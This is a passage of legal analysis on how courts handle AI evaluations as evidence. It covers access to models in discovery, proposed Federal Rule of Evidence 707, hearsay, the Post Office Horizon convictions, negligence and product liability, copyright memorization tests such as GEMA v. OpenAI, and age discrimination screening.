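Cen and colleagues generalize from such compromises, arguing that one kind of access can often substitute for another, so a court should ask what a party needs to prove before it decides what that party may see. For example, good documentation and enough computing power for thorough tests might make up for limited access to a model. But a substitute must still provide evidence on the question at issue. Workday offered Mobley training data, which could show what its software had learned from. He needed records of who applied and what happened to them to find out whether the software rejected some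 groups more often.

Cen and colleagues propose a test in three parts for judges who have to settle these disputes:

1. Does the party need more access? The request fails if the party can already prove its claim, or if it could not do so even with everything the developer has.
2. Is the request proportionate? The judge compares its benefit and risk with those of the minimum access needed to reproduce the basis of the claim.
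3. Is there a safer alternative? The developer may offer a substitute that serves the same purpose, such as a supervised search, or may accept an adverse inference instead of giving access.

The second part uses a formula. A request passes if

$$\frac{\text{benefit of requested access}}{\text{risk of requested access}} \;\ge\; \frac{\text{benefit of minimum access}}{\text{risk of minimum access}}$$

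Cen and colleagues measure the benefit by what the party would have to spend to get equivalent access some other way. The risk is the developer's possible loss multiplied by its probability. With invented figures for the chatbot case, the calculation might look like this:

| Access | Benefit | Risk | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries to the version that injured the user (the minimum) | $300,000 | $30,000 | 10 |
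| 20,000 anonymized conversations | $600,000 | $40,000 | 15 |
| The model's weights | $50 million | $20 million | 2.5 |

The claimant would get the conversations but not the weights, which seems sensible. But the formula can give strange results. The $20 million risk could be a 2 percent chance of a leak that would cost $1 billion. If better security cut that chance to 0.4 percent, the risk would fall to $4 million and the ratio would rise to 12.5. The claimant could then demand the weights, even though they might add nothing to its proof of how often the chatbot gave harmful answers. The developer could not offer queries instead, because the third part of the test rules out any substitute with a lower ratio.

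The formula can also be too strict. If the chatbot were still open to the public, letting the claimant send it prompts might put only $300 at risk. The minimum ratio would then be 1,000, and the request for conversations would fail.

Cen and colleagues do not measure benefit by the chance of proving the claim, because nobody can know that chance in advance. But judges routinely estimate how useful evidence would be when they decide whether a request is proportionate. The three questions are a good guide for a judge, and they work better without the formula.

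### What each side in the chatbot case would need to see

In the invented chatbot case, the claimant's most urgent step is to ask the developer to preserve the version that injured the user, the system prompt and settings, the filters around the model, and the record of the user's conversation. A developer that has already retired that version may have to restore it or explain why it cannot.

The claimant would also want a random sample of ordinary conversations from the period before the injury. If 0.5 percent of them contained a harmful answer, a sample of 20,000 would include about 100, which is enough to estimate the rate at between roughly 0.4 and 0.6 percent. A scorer that catches 80 percent of harmful answers and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones would flag about 280 conversations. People could check those and a sample of the rest by hand. The same logs would show what share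 of ordinary conversations are long, which the claimant needs to correct its figure of 14 in 1,000.

To challenge the developer's result of zero in 520, the claimant needs the prompts, the complete answers, the scorer's instructions and its verdict on each answer. The claimant also needs the testing program's code, which is short and could show whether the program counted a missing verdict as safe. The model's weights and training data would add little on this point. If the developer wants to rely on its test but refuses to show the transcripts, the judge could allow it to keep them secret but exclude the result, much as the Houston judge protected the software but not the policy that depended on it.

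The developer should also have access to all 1,000 recorded conversations, an account of how the claimant's side chose them, and the results of any other tests that side ran but left out. In *Pickett*, the court noted that secrecy would be just as serious a problem for prosecutors if a defendant used TrueAllele to prove his innocence.

Neither side may be able to get the other's scorer. If each scorer is a commercial model from a company outside the lawsuit, its owner could retire it before trial. Both sides should therefore save every answer with its score, so that people can judge the answers afresh even if nobody can run the original scorer.

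## Machine output offered without an expert

A party with an evaluation's answers and scores must still put them before the jury. In the invented chatbot case, the developer could do this by calling the engineer who started its test. The engineer would testify that the program sent 520 prompts to the chatbot, that the scorer checked the answers, and that the screen showed no harmful ones. If the claimant's lawyer asked how often the scorer misses a harmful answer, the engineer could truthfully say they didn't know.

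Rule 702 governs witnesses who give expert opinions. The engineer gave no opinion, and the only one came from the scorer, which is not a witness. The committee that drafts the federal evidence rules has been studying this gap for three years. Its chair's *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) gives the example of facial recognition evidence from someone who merely "pressed the button" and does not know how the system works.

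The gap can leave a party better off without an expert than with one. Papers that the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) compiled for its May meeting describe two cases in which judges rejected an expert's evidence because the expert could not explain the tool behind it. In *Jackson v. Nuvasive*, a federal judge in Delaware excluded a damages expert who had used a commercial program to score the importance of patents but did not know how it calculated the scores. In *Matter of Weber*, a New York judge rejected calculations that an expert had checked with Microsoft Copilot. The expert could not recall his prompt, and when the judge entered one repeatedly, Copilot gave a different figure each time. If a clerk had read out the programs' results, Rule 702 might not have applied.

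The Justice Department thinks other rules already cover machine output offered without an expert, but each has a weakness. Rule 901(b)(9) lets a party authenticate a program's output by showing that the process gives accurate results. The judge asks only whether a reasonable jury could find this, which is a lower standard than Rule 702's "more likely than not." Rule 902(13) lets the party make this showing with a written certificate instead of a witness. Rule 701 bars ordinary witnesses from giving opinions that require specialized knowledge, but an engineer can claim to be repeating a result, not giving an opinion.

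Rule 403, on misleading evidence, is also less useful than it appears. The committee's reporter, who drafts its proposals, points out that when judges weigh the value of evidence, they usually assume that jurors will believe it. In 1981, a federal appeals court held that a trial judge was wrong to discount test results because he doubted them.

A judge can still stretch the authentication rules to keep doubtful output from the jury. In one federal prosecution, the evidence was messages from SkyECC, an encrypted messaging service. European police had intercepted the data and used several programs, possibly including AI, to decrypt and organize it. The US government offered only a certificate that European authorities had collected the data, and disclaimed any technical knowledge of the process. The judge found the certificate insufficient because it did nothing to establish the data's origins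 or reliability. The reporter thought the judge had arguably treated a question of reliability as one of authenticity. Another judge could have applied the lower standard for authenticity and admitted the messages.

### Why a program is not a witness

Hearsay is an out-of-court statement that a party offers to prove that its contents are true. Courts generally exclude it because the other side cannot cross-examine the speaker. But the federal rules define a statement as something a person asserts, so a program cannot make one.

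The Ninth Circuit applied this definition in *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015). The defendant, accused of entering the United States illegally, said that agents had arrested him on the Mexican side of the border. Prosecutors showed the jury a Google Earth image with a pin at the coordinates an agent had recorded. The court held that the pin was not hearsay because the program had placed it automatically, though a pin placed and labeled by a person would have been. It treated any concern about the program's accuracy as a matter for the authentication rules.

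The Constitution also gives criminal defendants the right to confront the witnesses against them. In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors violate this right if their expert tells the jury what an absent laboratory analyst reported. Furman notes that lower courts disagree about whether the expert may still rely on the report without disclosing it, though most appear to think the expert may not. The right protects defendants when a person's statements are involved, but it does not help with the part of the work that a program did, because there is nobody to call as a witness. For TrueAllele, New York's highest court accepted cross-examination of Perlin as enough. The right does not apply in civil lawsuits such as the chatbot case.

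Andrea Roth, the law professor who first proposed a new rule, has pointed out that some AI systems can answer questions. The judge in *Weber* asked Copilot whether its calculations were reliable enough for court, and it recommended having experts verify them. But a language model that is asked why it flagged an answer generates new text, which may not describe what produced the flag. A more informative test would be to change one detail of the answer, such as the dose of a medicine, and have the model score the answer again. An expert would have to design that experiment and explain the result.

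### The fight over proposed Rule 707

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules agreed in November 2024 to draft a rule for machine-generated evidence. One early example was software that draws conclusions about DNA samples, according to Law360's *Judiciary Advisers Back Development Of AI Evidence Rules* (2024). In May 2025, the committee recommended publishing a draft for comment (Furman, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, 2025). The comment period ran from August 2025 to February 2026.

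Draft Rule 707 had two sentences. The first required machine-generated evidence offered without an expert to meet the requirements of Rule 702(a) to (d) if Rule 702 would have applied had a witness testified to it. The second exempted "simple scientific instruments", such as a digital thermometer. The committee wrote a separate rule because it had amended Rule 702 as recently as 2023 and did not want to add a special section on machines to a general rule.

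Of the 59 comments on Rule 707, three supported it without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. Some of the objections contradicted each other.

Many lawyers feared that the rule would exclude too much, because they read "machine-generated" to include emails, dashcam videos, fetal heart monitors and trucking logs. The reporter replied that the rule would cover only output that would be expert opinion if it came from a person, so it would not cover a dashcam recording of a crash. The New York City Bar Association suggested separating machines that measure from machines that draw inferences.

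Others feared that the rule would admit too much by creating an official route for AI evidence without an expert. Roth answered that this route already exists and that the rule would make it harder to use. She was right about the current law, but the critics had a reasonable complaint about the wording, which listed conditions for admission without saying that an expert was required. In November 2025, the committee added to the accompanying note a warning that the conditions would be hard to meet without an expert, but a note cannot override a rule's text.

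The Justice Department argued that the rule was premature, since its supporters had found only a handful of cases. It also worried that a party might need two experts, one to draw a conclusion from an AI result and another to vouch for the AI. The American Civil Liberties Union and a federal public defender replied that the problem already occurs in criminal cases, where police officers present results from tools they were trained to operate but do not understand. The small number of published rulings is weak evidence that the problem is rare, because judges seldom write opinions about the reliability of evidence when no rule clearly requires it to be reliable.

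Commenters also disagreed about whether a standard designed for people suits machines. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, pointed out that an AI system's reliability depends on its training data, which Rule 702 does not mention. The Washington Legal Foundation wanted a higher standard for output offered without an expert, because nobody can cross-examine a machine. The reporter answered that courts already apply Rule 702 to AI when an expert relies on it, and that they should not apply a different test to the same program when there is no expert. This is a convincing reason to use the same standard, but it does not remove the foundation's concern, because a jury that hears from no expert has less help finding the program's mistakes.

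### The redraft and the decision to wait

On May 7, 2026, the committee settled on a redraft that answered several of these complaints.

| | Draft published in August 2025 | Redraft of May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence covered | Machine-generated evidence, except from simple scientific instruments | Products of artificial intelligence |
| Standard | Refers to Rule 702(a) to (d) | Lists the same four requirements separately |
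| Need for an expert | Not in the text | Ordinarily required to show that the AI is reliable, but other proof allowed in exceptional circumstances |
| Advance notice | Not in the text | Reasonable notice to the other side |

The redraft borrows a 2020 statute's definition of AI as a machine-based system that pursues objectives set by people and makes predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. A chatbot easily fits this definition, but STRmix may not, since a lawyer could argue that it calculates a ratio and doesn't predict or decide anything. The narrower wording might therefore exclude the kind of program the committee had in mind in 2024. Roth had wanted the rule to cover any sufficiently analytical conclusion from an algorithm, whether or not the algorithm used machine learning.

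The note to the redraft suggests that the judge ask whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar to the case, what records it keeps, and whether someone can reproduce or audit the output. It also suggests asking whether people independent of the developer have evaluated the system and whether the other side can get access to it. Courts have asked largely the same questions about DNA software.

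Under the redraft, a party could call an expert to satisfy the judge before trial and then present the output to the jury without one. The note acknowledges this and recommends warning jurors not to assume that a machine's output is reliable. Lawyers for Civil Justice, a group that campaigns on court rules, later asked the committee in *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* to consider whether anyone can properly test such evidence at trial without an expert to cross-examine. A warning seems a poor substitute for an expert because it does not tell jurors what kind of mistake to look for.

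The redraft differed enough to need a new round of public comment, which the committee decided not to start. Overley (2026), in *Judiciary Panel Punts AI Rules, Mulls Judges' Survey Results*, reported that the committee first wanted to hear from technologists and lawyers at a fall symposium and was still reviewing a survey of nearly 1,000 judges. According to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026), the rule could not take effect for more than three years.

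The committee scheduled its next meeting for October 15 in Boston. The judiciary's work on AI rules has stalled amid protests from lawyers and judges, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*. The committee above it, which approves proposals for publication, next meets on January 5, 2027, according to PolicyRisk's *Appellate Rules Committee Sets October Hybrid Meeting Date*. For now, federal judges have to apply the existing rules when machine output is offered without an expert.

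### Treating AI output as hearsay

Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, would instead extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI and use the existing exceptions to decide which of them juries should hear. The abstract of his article, reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), gives the example of a police officer who testifies that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant was the perpetrator. No evidence rule squarely prevents this, though the same conclusion repeated from a bystander would generally be inadmissible hearsay.

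His proposal would handle the ChatGPT example more simply than Rule 707. The judge could exclude the testimony without examining how ChatGPT works, just as a judge can exclude a bystander's remark without checking the bystander's eyesight.

The exceptions to the hearsay rule are more of a problem, because many of them rest on assumptions about people. One admits a remark made in the shock of a startling event, on the theory that the speaker had no time to invent a lie. This reasoning doesn't obviously apply to a language model. Another admits records that a business makes routinely, unless the opponent shows that they are untrustworthy. A developer that scores thousands of its chatbot's answers every day might argue that the scores are such records. But a scorer can make the same mistake every day, and the opponent, who knows less about the scorer than the developer does, would have to expose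 it.

### The English presumption and the Post Office

English criminal law placed a similar burden on defendants, with disastrous results. A 1984 statute required prosecutors who relied on a computer record to prove the computer was working properly. The Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, considered this impractical, partly because it thought most computer errors were either obvious or caused by wrong data. Parliament repealed the requirement in 1999. Courts then returned to an older presumption that a machine was working properly unless there was evidence otherwise. Once a defendant produced such evidence, the prosecution again had to prove the machine was reliable.

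The presumption covers how the machine processes data but not whether the data are accurate. Under a 2003 statute, if a computer's output depends on information that a person supplied, the prosecution must prove that the information was accurate. The same statute preserves the presumption that a mechanical device was properly set.

Between 1999 and 2015, the Post Office and other authorities prosecuted more than 900 people who ran or worked in post office branches. Many of the cases depended on Horizon, an accounting system from Fujitsu. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, prosecutors treated it as a real loss and accused the branch's manager of theft or false accounting.

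A manager could argue that Horizon was wrong, but needed evidence of a fault to displace the presumption, and Fujitsu and the Post Office held most of that evidence. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, was accused of stealing about £74,000. Her lawyers repeatedly asked for Horizon's records but got only some of them. Shortly before her trial in October 2010, a Fujitsu engineer wrote an account of a bug that had caused discrepancies at about 60 branches, but nobody told her lawyers. The jury convicted her, and she was pregnant when the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison.

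In December 2019, the High Court ruled on Horizon in a civil case that 555 claimants had brought against the Post Office. Mr Justice Fraser found that the original version was not "remotely robust". Bugs in Horizon had created false shortfalls in branch accounts many times. Fujitsu's staff could also change a branch's transactions remotely without the manager's knowledge.

The Court of Appeal quashed Misra's conviction and 38 others in April 2021. It found that the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon's reliability or disclose what it knew, and had in effect tried to make defendants prove that no money was missing. Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute in May 2024.

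Missing records, as well as the presumption, weakened Misra's defense. Its computer expert testified at the trial, but he lacked the records that would have supported his doubts. If prosecutors had been required to prove that Horizon worked, they might have called a Fujitsu engineer to say so. In 2020, a group of lawyers and computer scientists, including the barrister Paul Marshall, proposed a remedy for both problems. A party relying on a computer system would first have to disclose the system's known bugs and error records. If these showed a problem that could matter, that party would have to prove that the problem had not affected the evidence.

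In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence on whether and how to change the presumption. The ministry proposed to focus on software-generated evidence and exclude routine digital material such as text messages and photographs. The call closed that April.

The presumption would suit an AI scorer even less than it suited Horizon. A system that reports a £1,000 shortfall that doesn't exist is malfunctioning, but a scorer that labels a dangerous answer harmless may be working as designed, because every such model makes some mistakes. Proof that the scorer was "working properly" would therefore establish very little about whether its labels were right.

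### When one model tests another

Each side's evaluation in the chatbot case contains two kinds of AI output, which raise different legal questions. The first is the chatbot's answers. The claimant complains that some of them were dangerous and does not offer them as true, so they are events in the case, like the words of a threat. Neither Bellin's proposal nor Rule 707 would normally stop a jury from reading them.

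The second is the scorer's verdicts. A court would expect a doctor to give an opinion on whether an answer about a medicine is harmful. Both sides offer their verdicts as true, so the redraft of Rule 707 would apply if no expert testified. Under Bellin's proposal, the verdicts would be hearsay.

The engineer who ran the test could not meet the redraft's requirements. But neither side would need a witness who can trace a verdict through the scorer's weights, which nobody can do. The best witness would be someone who had compared the scorer's verdicts with human ones on similar answers and could say how often the scorer was wrong. A doctor could explain why a particular answer was dangerous, but might know nothing about the scorer's error rate. The Justice Department foresaw a need for two experts in this situation.

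The claimant can avoid the problem by having a doctor read the 14 flagged answers. If the doctor finds that 9 are harmful, the doctor can testify to at least 9 harmful answers, however reliable the scorer is. The developer, however, needs someone to either vouch for its scorer or read all 520 answers.

The problem grows if AI does more of the work. The reporter's papers list AI summaries of large amounts of evidence among the things courts can soon expect. Suppose a model also plays the user, deciding what to ask next in each conversation, and another writes the final report. An engineer could then present a report whose prompts, verdicts and conclusions no person had examined. To defend it, an expert would need the full record of each conversation, the instructions to every model, and a sample that people had checked. Failing to save even the prompt counted against the expert in *Weber*.

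### A system card with no one behind it

A system card is a document written by people, even when AI produced its figures, so the ordinary hearsay rule applies to it. Whether the rule excludes the card depends on who offers it and why.

| Who offers the system card, and why | Hearsay | Proof that the evaluation was reliable |
|---|---|---|
| The claimant, to show that the developer knew of a risk | No, because the claimant need not prove that the figures are true | Not needed |
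| The claimant, to prove how often the chatbot gave harmful answers | No, because a party's own statements are exempt when its opponent offers them | Perhaps needed under the redraft |
| The developer, to prove that the chatbot was safe | Yes, unless an exception applies | Needed under the redraft, and under Rule 702 if an expert relies on the figures |

A system card would be easiest to admit as evidence against the company that published it. If the card reported that 2 percent of answers to medical questions were dangerous, a claimant could use it to show that the company had been warned, even if the true figure was 1 percent.

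Oddly, the redraft has no exemption for a party's own statements, which matters for the second use. A developer could therefore publish a harm rate from an AI scorer and then object in court that the claimant had not proved the scorer reliable. A judge might answer that the claimant is offering the developer's statement, not the scorer's output, but the redraft does not settle which description is right.

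To offer the system card in its own favor, the developer would probably have to call a witness. It could argue that the card is a routine business record, but companies also write system cards to persuade customers and regulators, which gives a judge reason to doubt their neutrality. Even if the card got past the hearsay rule, a judge applying the redraft would ask who could show that the evaluation was reliable.

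### Would published validation tests be enough?

The redraft's exception for "other proof" might seem to cover a scorer with good published test results. The committee's note gives "convincing validation tests and objective studies indicating a low rate of error" as an example of proof that could replace an expert. A judge could read such studies before trial, because the rules of evidence mostly do not bind judges when they decide what to admit.

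But a later passage of the note advises judges to exclude, in most cases, the output of systems whose results nobody can explain, which includes any scorer based on a large language model. The party offering the output can overcome this by showing "through an expert" how the system was trained and by establishing a low error rate, for example with validation studies. An earlier version of this passage, which the committee approved in November 2025, did not mention an expert. Together, the two passages suggest that published tests could replace an expert for an AI system that people can explain, but would only support the expert's testimony for a language model. The note is guidance, so a judge could still read the exception more generously.

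The tests would also have to match the case. The scorer in the study of prompt wordings agreed well with human raters, but that agreement was measured on requests for help with causing harm, so it would be weak evidence that the scorer can recognize a wrong dose. A "low rate of error" can also mislead, since even a 1 percent rate of false flags could account for most of the claimant's 14 flags.

The jury might never hear the scorer's published error rate. Under the hearsay rules, a party can read a published study to jurors as proof of its findings only in connection with an expert's testimony. If the developer used the exception to avoid calling an expert, the judge could rely on the error rate to admit the result of zero in 520, while the jurors heard only the result. The claimant could pay for an expert to present the error rate.

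The strongest case for the exception would rest on an independent study that tested the same version of the scorer, with the same instructions, on the same kind of answers. But a developer with such a study would usually find it easier to call one of the researchers as a witness than to prove that its circumstances were exceptional.

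## AI evaluations as proof in lawsuits

An evaluation that is too weak to prove one claim may be ample proof of another. In the invented chatbot case, the jury might have to answer five questions, and either side could offer a test result on any of them:

- Was the chatbot defective, meaning less safe than the law requires a product to be?
- Could the developer have used a safer design?
- Did the developer know of the risk before the injury?
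- Did it take reasonable care?
- Did the chatbot cause this particular injury?

In American law, these questions arise mainly in negligence claims, which concern the developer's conduct, and product liability claims, which concern the product itself. In many states, a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even if it was careful. Courts have not settled whether a chatbot counts as a product. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan 2026) argues that negligence is a better fit for general-purpose models, partly because it takes more account of the benefits that a risky activity brings to other people.

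### Defect and safer design

*An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026) summarizes several ways courts judge a product's design. Some courts ask whether the product was as safe as consumers would expect, and some ask whether its risks outweigh its usefulness. Some also want the claimant to identify a reasonable alternative design.

An AI system's rate of harmful answers helps to prove a defect only if it applies to the version people used and the way they used it. Even then, jurors must compare that rate, say one harmful answer in 200, with what users could expect or with what a better design would have achieved.

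An evaluator can compare two versions of the chatbot to show that a safer design was feasible. False flags from the scorer inflate the claimant's harm rate, but in this comparison they make the safer version's benefit look smaller. Suppose the claimant reruns its 1,000 conversations with a filter for medical advice, and the number of flagged answers falls from 14 to 8, an apparent reduction of 43 percent. If the scorer wrongly flags 0.5 percent of harmless answers in both runs, about five flags in each run are false. The number of correct flags then falls from about nine to three, a reduction of 67 percent.

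In the comparison, the evaluator should also count how many harmless questions the filter refuses. A filter that refused every medical question would prevent wrong doses, but it would also make the chatbot useless to people with harmless questions.

The safer design must have been possible at the time, but later evidence can help show that it was. In *Sappington v. Skyjack* (2008), a federal appeals court let an expert use a standard to show that an alternative design was feasible, even though the standard was published after the product was made. If the chatbot's developer added a filter after the injury, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence would bar the claimant from using that change to prove a defect or negligence. The claimant could still use it to prove feasibility if the developer disputed that the filter was feasible.

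Some failures may be bad enough to make a test unnecessary. Ramakrishnan proposes that a negligence claim should reach the jury without further proof of carelessness when a model's behavior clearly violates legitimate expectations of safety. Product liability already has a similar rule for malfunctions. Under his proposal, a claimant could get to trial on the basis of one sufficiently dangerous answer, without having to show a harm rate.

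### What the developer knew

Suppose an engineer at the company read 40 of the chatbot's answers about medicines before its release, found two dangerous ones and emailed a manager. The email would be excellent proof that the company knew its chatbot could give dangerous advice about medicines, even though two in 40 is almost useless as an estimate of how often it does. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 17 percent.

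The hearsay rule does not keep the email out, just as it does not keep out a system card offered to show that the developer had been warned. The judge can tell jurors to consider the email only as evidence of knowledge. Jurors may find that hard to do, so the judge might still exclude the email under Rule 403 as too likely to mislead them.

The warning must concern the risk at issue and come early enough. A test that found the chatbot would explain lock-picking would not have warned anyone about wrong doses. In *Fillingane v. Siemens* (2002), Mississippi's Supreme Court held that an engineering standard published in 1975 did not by itself prove what the industry widely knew in 1974.

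One drawback of using tests this way is that, as Ramakrishnan warns, liability can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing poorly understood risks, although society depends heavily on them to find those risks. A developer that never tested could still be liable for failing to look, but the claimant would have to show what a reasonable test would have found, which is much harder than producing an email.

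### Technical standards and reasonable care

The developer can also offer its result of zero in 520 for the limited purpose of showing why it believed the chatbot was ready for release. The hearsay rule does not apply to that use either, and the test need not have been accurate. But the jury would still have to decide whether a careful company would have relied on the test.

A company can follow industry custom and still be negligent. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), tugboats without radios missed a storm warning, and their owners argued that tugs did not customarily carry radios. Judge Learned Hand found the owners negligent because a whole industry may be slow to adopt a useful device. Similarly, even if no chatbot developer tested long conversations, a jury could find that a reasonable developer would have.

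Courts treat written standards in much the same way. Hurwitz and Lu surveyed 107 cases and found that compliance with a standard almost never decides a case, and noncompliance rarely does by itself. ChatGPT drafted the survey from their outline and case summaries, and they revised it, so its account of any single case is worth checking against the court's opinion. Its main finding agrees with the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law. Under the *Restatement*, a product that violates a safety regulation is defective with respect to the risk the regulation addresses, but a product that complies may still be defective.

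States disagree about whether jurors in product liability cases should hear that a product complied with industry or government standards. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court ruled in *Sullivan v. Werner* (2023) that a manufacturer could not use such compliance to defend a design, because the evidence directs attention to the manufacturer's conduct instead of the product. In *Kim v. Toyota* (2018), California's Supreme Court allowed evidence of industry custom for limited purposes, such as showing whether an alternative design was feasible and what it would cost. So compliance with an AI testing standard might be central to a developer's defense in a negligence case but inadmissible in a Pennsylvania case about a defective design.

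A company can use a technical standard in its defense at trial and still lose. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a lawsuit over a crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, the company wanted to use an engineering standard that classifies driving systems by how much supervision they need. The judge allowed it, and in August 2025 the jury ordered Tesla to pay more than $240 million.

Passing its own evaluation gives a developer less protection than meeting an outside standard, because the developer chose both the test and the passing score. Hurwitz and Lu found that courts treat internal standards as relevant but not decisive. A passing result may be more useful against punitive damages, which punish conscious disregard of a risk, since a developer that tested in good faith was probably not ignoring danger. The evaluation would hurt the developer if it had released the chatbot after it failed.

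Advertising a result can create a separate problem. In *Herrera v. Sherrill* (2023), a federal judge in Maryland let experts testify that a company had promoted its product as meeting a technical standard without testing whether it did. Similar disputes may arise in the suits that state attorneys general have brought against OpenAI. Florida sued in June 2026, and eight other states sued in October. The eight allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not (*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Tech Policy Press, October 2026). If OpenAI defends itself with published evaluations, the states could ask whether the tests included children's conversations and whether the company overstated the results in public.

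### Did the chatbot cause this injury?

A harm rate cannot show what happened in one conversation, but the conversation's log can if the developer kept it. It is often harder to determine whether the injury would have happened without the defect, and a test can help answer part of that question.

Suppose an expert runs the user's conversation 200 times through the version that the user had, and gets 60 harmful answers. With a filter that the developer could have used, 200 runs produce 12. If the filter never turns a harmless answer into a harmful one, the chance that it would have prevented the answer this user received is

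$$1 - \frac{12/200}{60/200} = 0.8$$

Some courts use the same arithmetic for drugs and chemicals. When the Bendectin case returned to the appeals court in 1995, the judges wanted evidence that the drug had more than doubled the risk of birth defects. If the drug had less than doubled the risk, most of the affected children whose mothers took it would have been affected anyway. By that reasoning, the chatbot's filter would have to prevent more than half of the harmful answers.

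The 80 percent covers only the chatbot's answer, and the user might have ignored that answer or already decided to take the dose that caused the injury. Testing the chatbot can't show whether either happened, so the claimant would need testimony or medical records.

### Testing whether a model can recite a book

Courts have weighed AI evaluations in copyright suits, where experts prompt a language model to find out how much protected text it repeats. Researchers call it memorization when the model's parameters contain text from the training data, and regurgitation when the model produces that text.

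In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), thirteen authors sued Meta in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California for using their books to train its Llama models. Meta admitted copying the books but argued that this was fair use, a defense that depends heavily on whether the copying harms the market for the original. The authors argued, among other things, that people could get text from Llama instead of buying the books.

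Meta's expert tried to make the models regurgitate the authors' books with adversarial prompting, a method designed to extract training data. No model produced more than 50 words and punctuation marks from the books. The authors' expert got that many in 60 percent of tests on the Llama model most prone to regurgitation. She conceded that Llama could not reproduce "any significant percentage" of the books.

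The 60 percent figure measures how often a test succeeded, not how much of a book the model could produce. Fifty words are about 0.06 percent of a 90,000-word novel. Judge Vince Chhabria noted that an earlier court had found no significant market harm when Google showed users snippets that could add up to 16 percent of a book. He did not have to choose between the two experts' results because they were so similar.

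Chhabria thought the authors had neglected a much stronger theory, that Llama would flood the market with competing books. They offered no evidence that this would affect their own sales, while Meta's expert reported that the release of Llama 3 had no discernible effect on those sales. The theory would have been difficult to test because Chhabria said the right comparison was with a world in which developers had not trained language models on copyrighted books. An expert would have had to estimate what a model trained without such books could write. He ruled for Meta on the training claim but stressed that the decision covered only these thirteen authors and the evidence they presented.

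### Song lyrics in Munich

Meta had trained Llama to avoid repeating its training data, so the experts' tests could show what users could extract but were weaker evidence of what the model's parameters contained. In November 2025, a German court had to decide what a model's parameters contained.

GEMA, which collects royalties for German composers and lyricists, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. In *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), the Munich Regional Court (LG München I) considered whether two of OpenAI's models, 4 and 4o, contained the lyrics. OpenAI did not dispute that it had trained the models on them.

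GEMA's lawyers asked the chatbot for the lyrics of each song by title, then for the chorus and verses. In some tests they used a custom version of the chatbot with web search turned off. The chatbot answered with altered but clearly recognizable versions of the lyrics.

OpenAI replied that the answers were inconsistent and that GEMA had provoked them by trying its prompts repeatedly. GEMA had also told the custom chatbot that it was an expert who knew all song lyrics and could reproduce them correctly. To show how easily a user can steer a model, OpenAI posed 13 small puzzles, each with a one-word or one-number answer. When joined, these answers included lines from two of the songs.

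The judges agreed that users can provoke an output, but the demonstration backfired because they thought the puzzles showed how much steering this took, whereas GEMA had simply asked for the lyrics. They also ruled out coincidence because the lyrics were too long and complex. They wrote that comparing known training data with the answers to simple prompts can prove memorization if the text is long enough.

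The Munich Regional Court held that both the memorized lyrics and the chatbot's answers infringed copyright (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*). A law firm's case tracker, *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, lists the case as pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich.

The judges were right to give OpenAI's complaint about inconsistency little weight. Reciting the lyrics on some attempts is enough to show that the model contains them, just as finding a book on the third visit is enough to show that a library owns it. The complaint would be serious if GEMA had claimed that the chatbot usually recited lyrics on request, because answers selected from repeated attempts cannot establish how often it does so.

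Selection matters more when a resemblance could be accidental. In July 2026, LG München I (2026) ruled for GEMA again, this time against Suno, whose AI system generates music. GEMA's side had entered the original lyrics, the title and a musical style, without specifying a melody. It entered the same prompt 176 times for the song "Atemlos durch die Nacht", 124 times for "Big in Japan" and only four times for "Mambo No. 5". GEMA said that it had selected the output for each song that showed the infringement most strikingly, and that the other outputs also infringed copyright.

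Suno produces two recordings per prompt, so 176 prompts yield 352 recordings. Suppose, for illustration, that each recording has a one in 500 chance of resembling a given melody by coincidence. The chance of at least one accidental resemblance would be about 50 percent among 352 recordings, but only 1.6 percent among the eight recordings for "Mambo No. 5." If the chance per attempt were one in a billion, as it might be for a long text, the chance of at least one match in 352 attempts would still be only about one in 2.8 million. An expert who selects the best result should therefore report the number of attempts and the chance of a coincidental match on each.

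GEMA also argued that Suno must have known about memorization, or should have known, at least since a 2021 study in which Carlini and colleagues extracted training data from a language model. The study was a warning about the general problem, but it did not show that Suno's music model had it.

### What a test for discrimination would have to show

In *Mobley v. Workday*, Mobley claims, among other things, that Workday's software for screening job applicants disadvantages people aged 40 or over. In May 2025, a federal judge in California let Mobley also pursue this claim on behalf of other applicants. Under the theory of disparate impact, they must identify a practice that disproportionately affects older applicants, but they do not have to prove that anyone intended to discriminate.

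The obvious test compares how many people in each group pass the screening. It can mislead if the groups apply for different jobs. In this invented example, the software treats both age groups identically within each job:

| | Under 40, passed | 40 or over, passed |
|---|---|---|
| Job A | 240 of 800 (30%) | 60 of 200 (30%) |
| Job B | 20 of 200 (10%) | 80 of 800 (10%) |
| Both jobs | 260 of 1,000 (26%) | 140 of 1,000 (14%) |

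Overall, older applicants pass about half as often as younger ones, but only because more of them applied for the job that is harder to get. Equal overall rates can also hide a disadvantage in every job. A useful test would therefore compare similarly qualified applicants for the same job and check whether each rejection came from the software or a recruiter.

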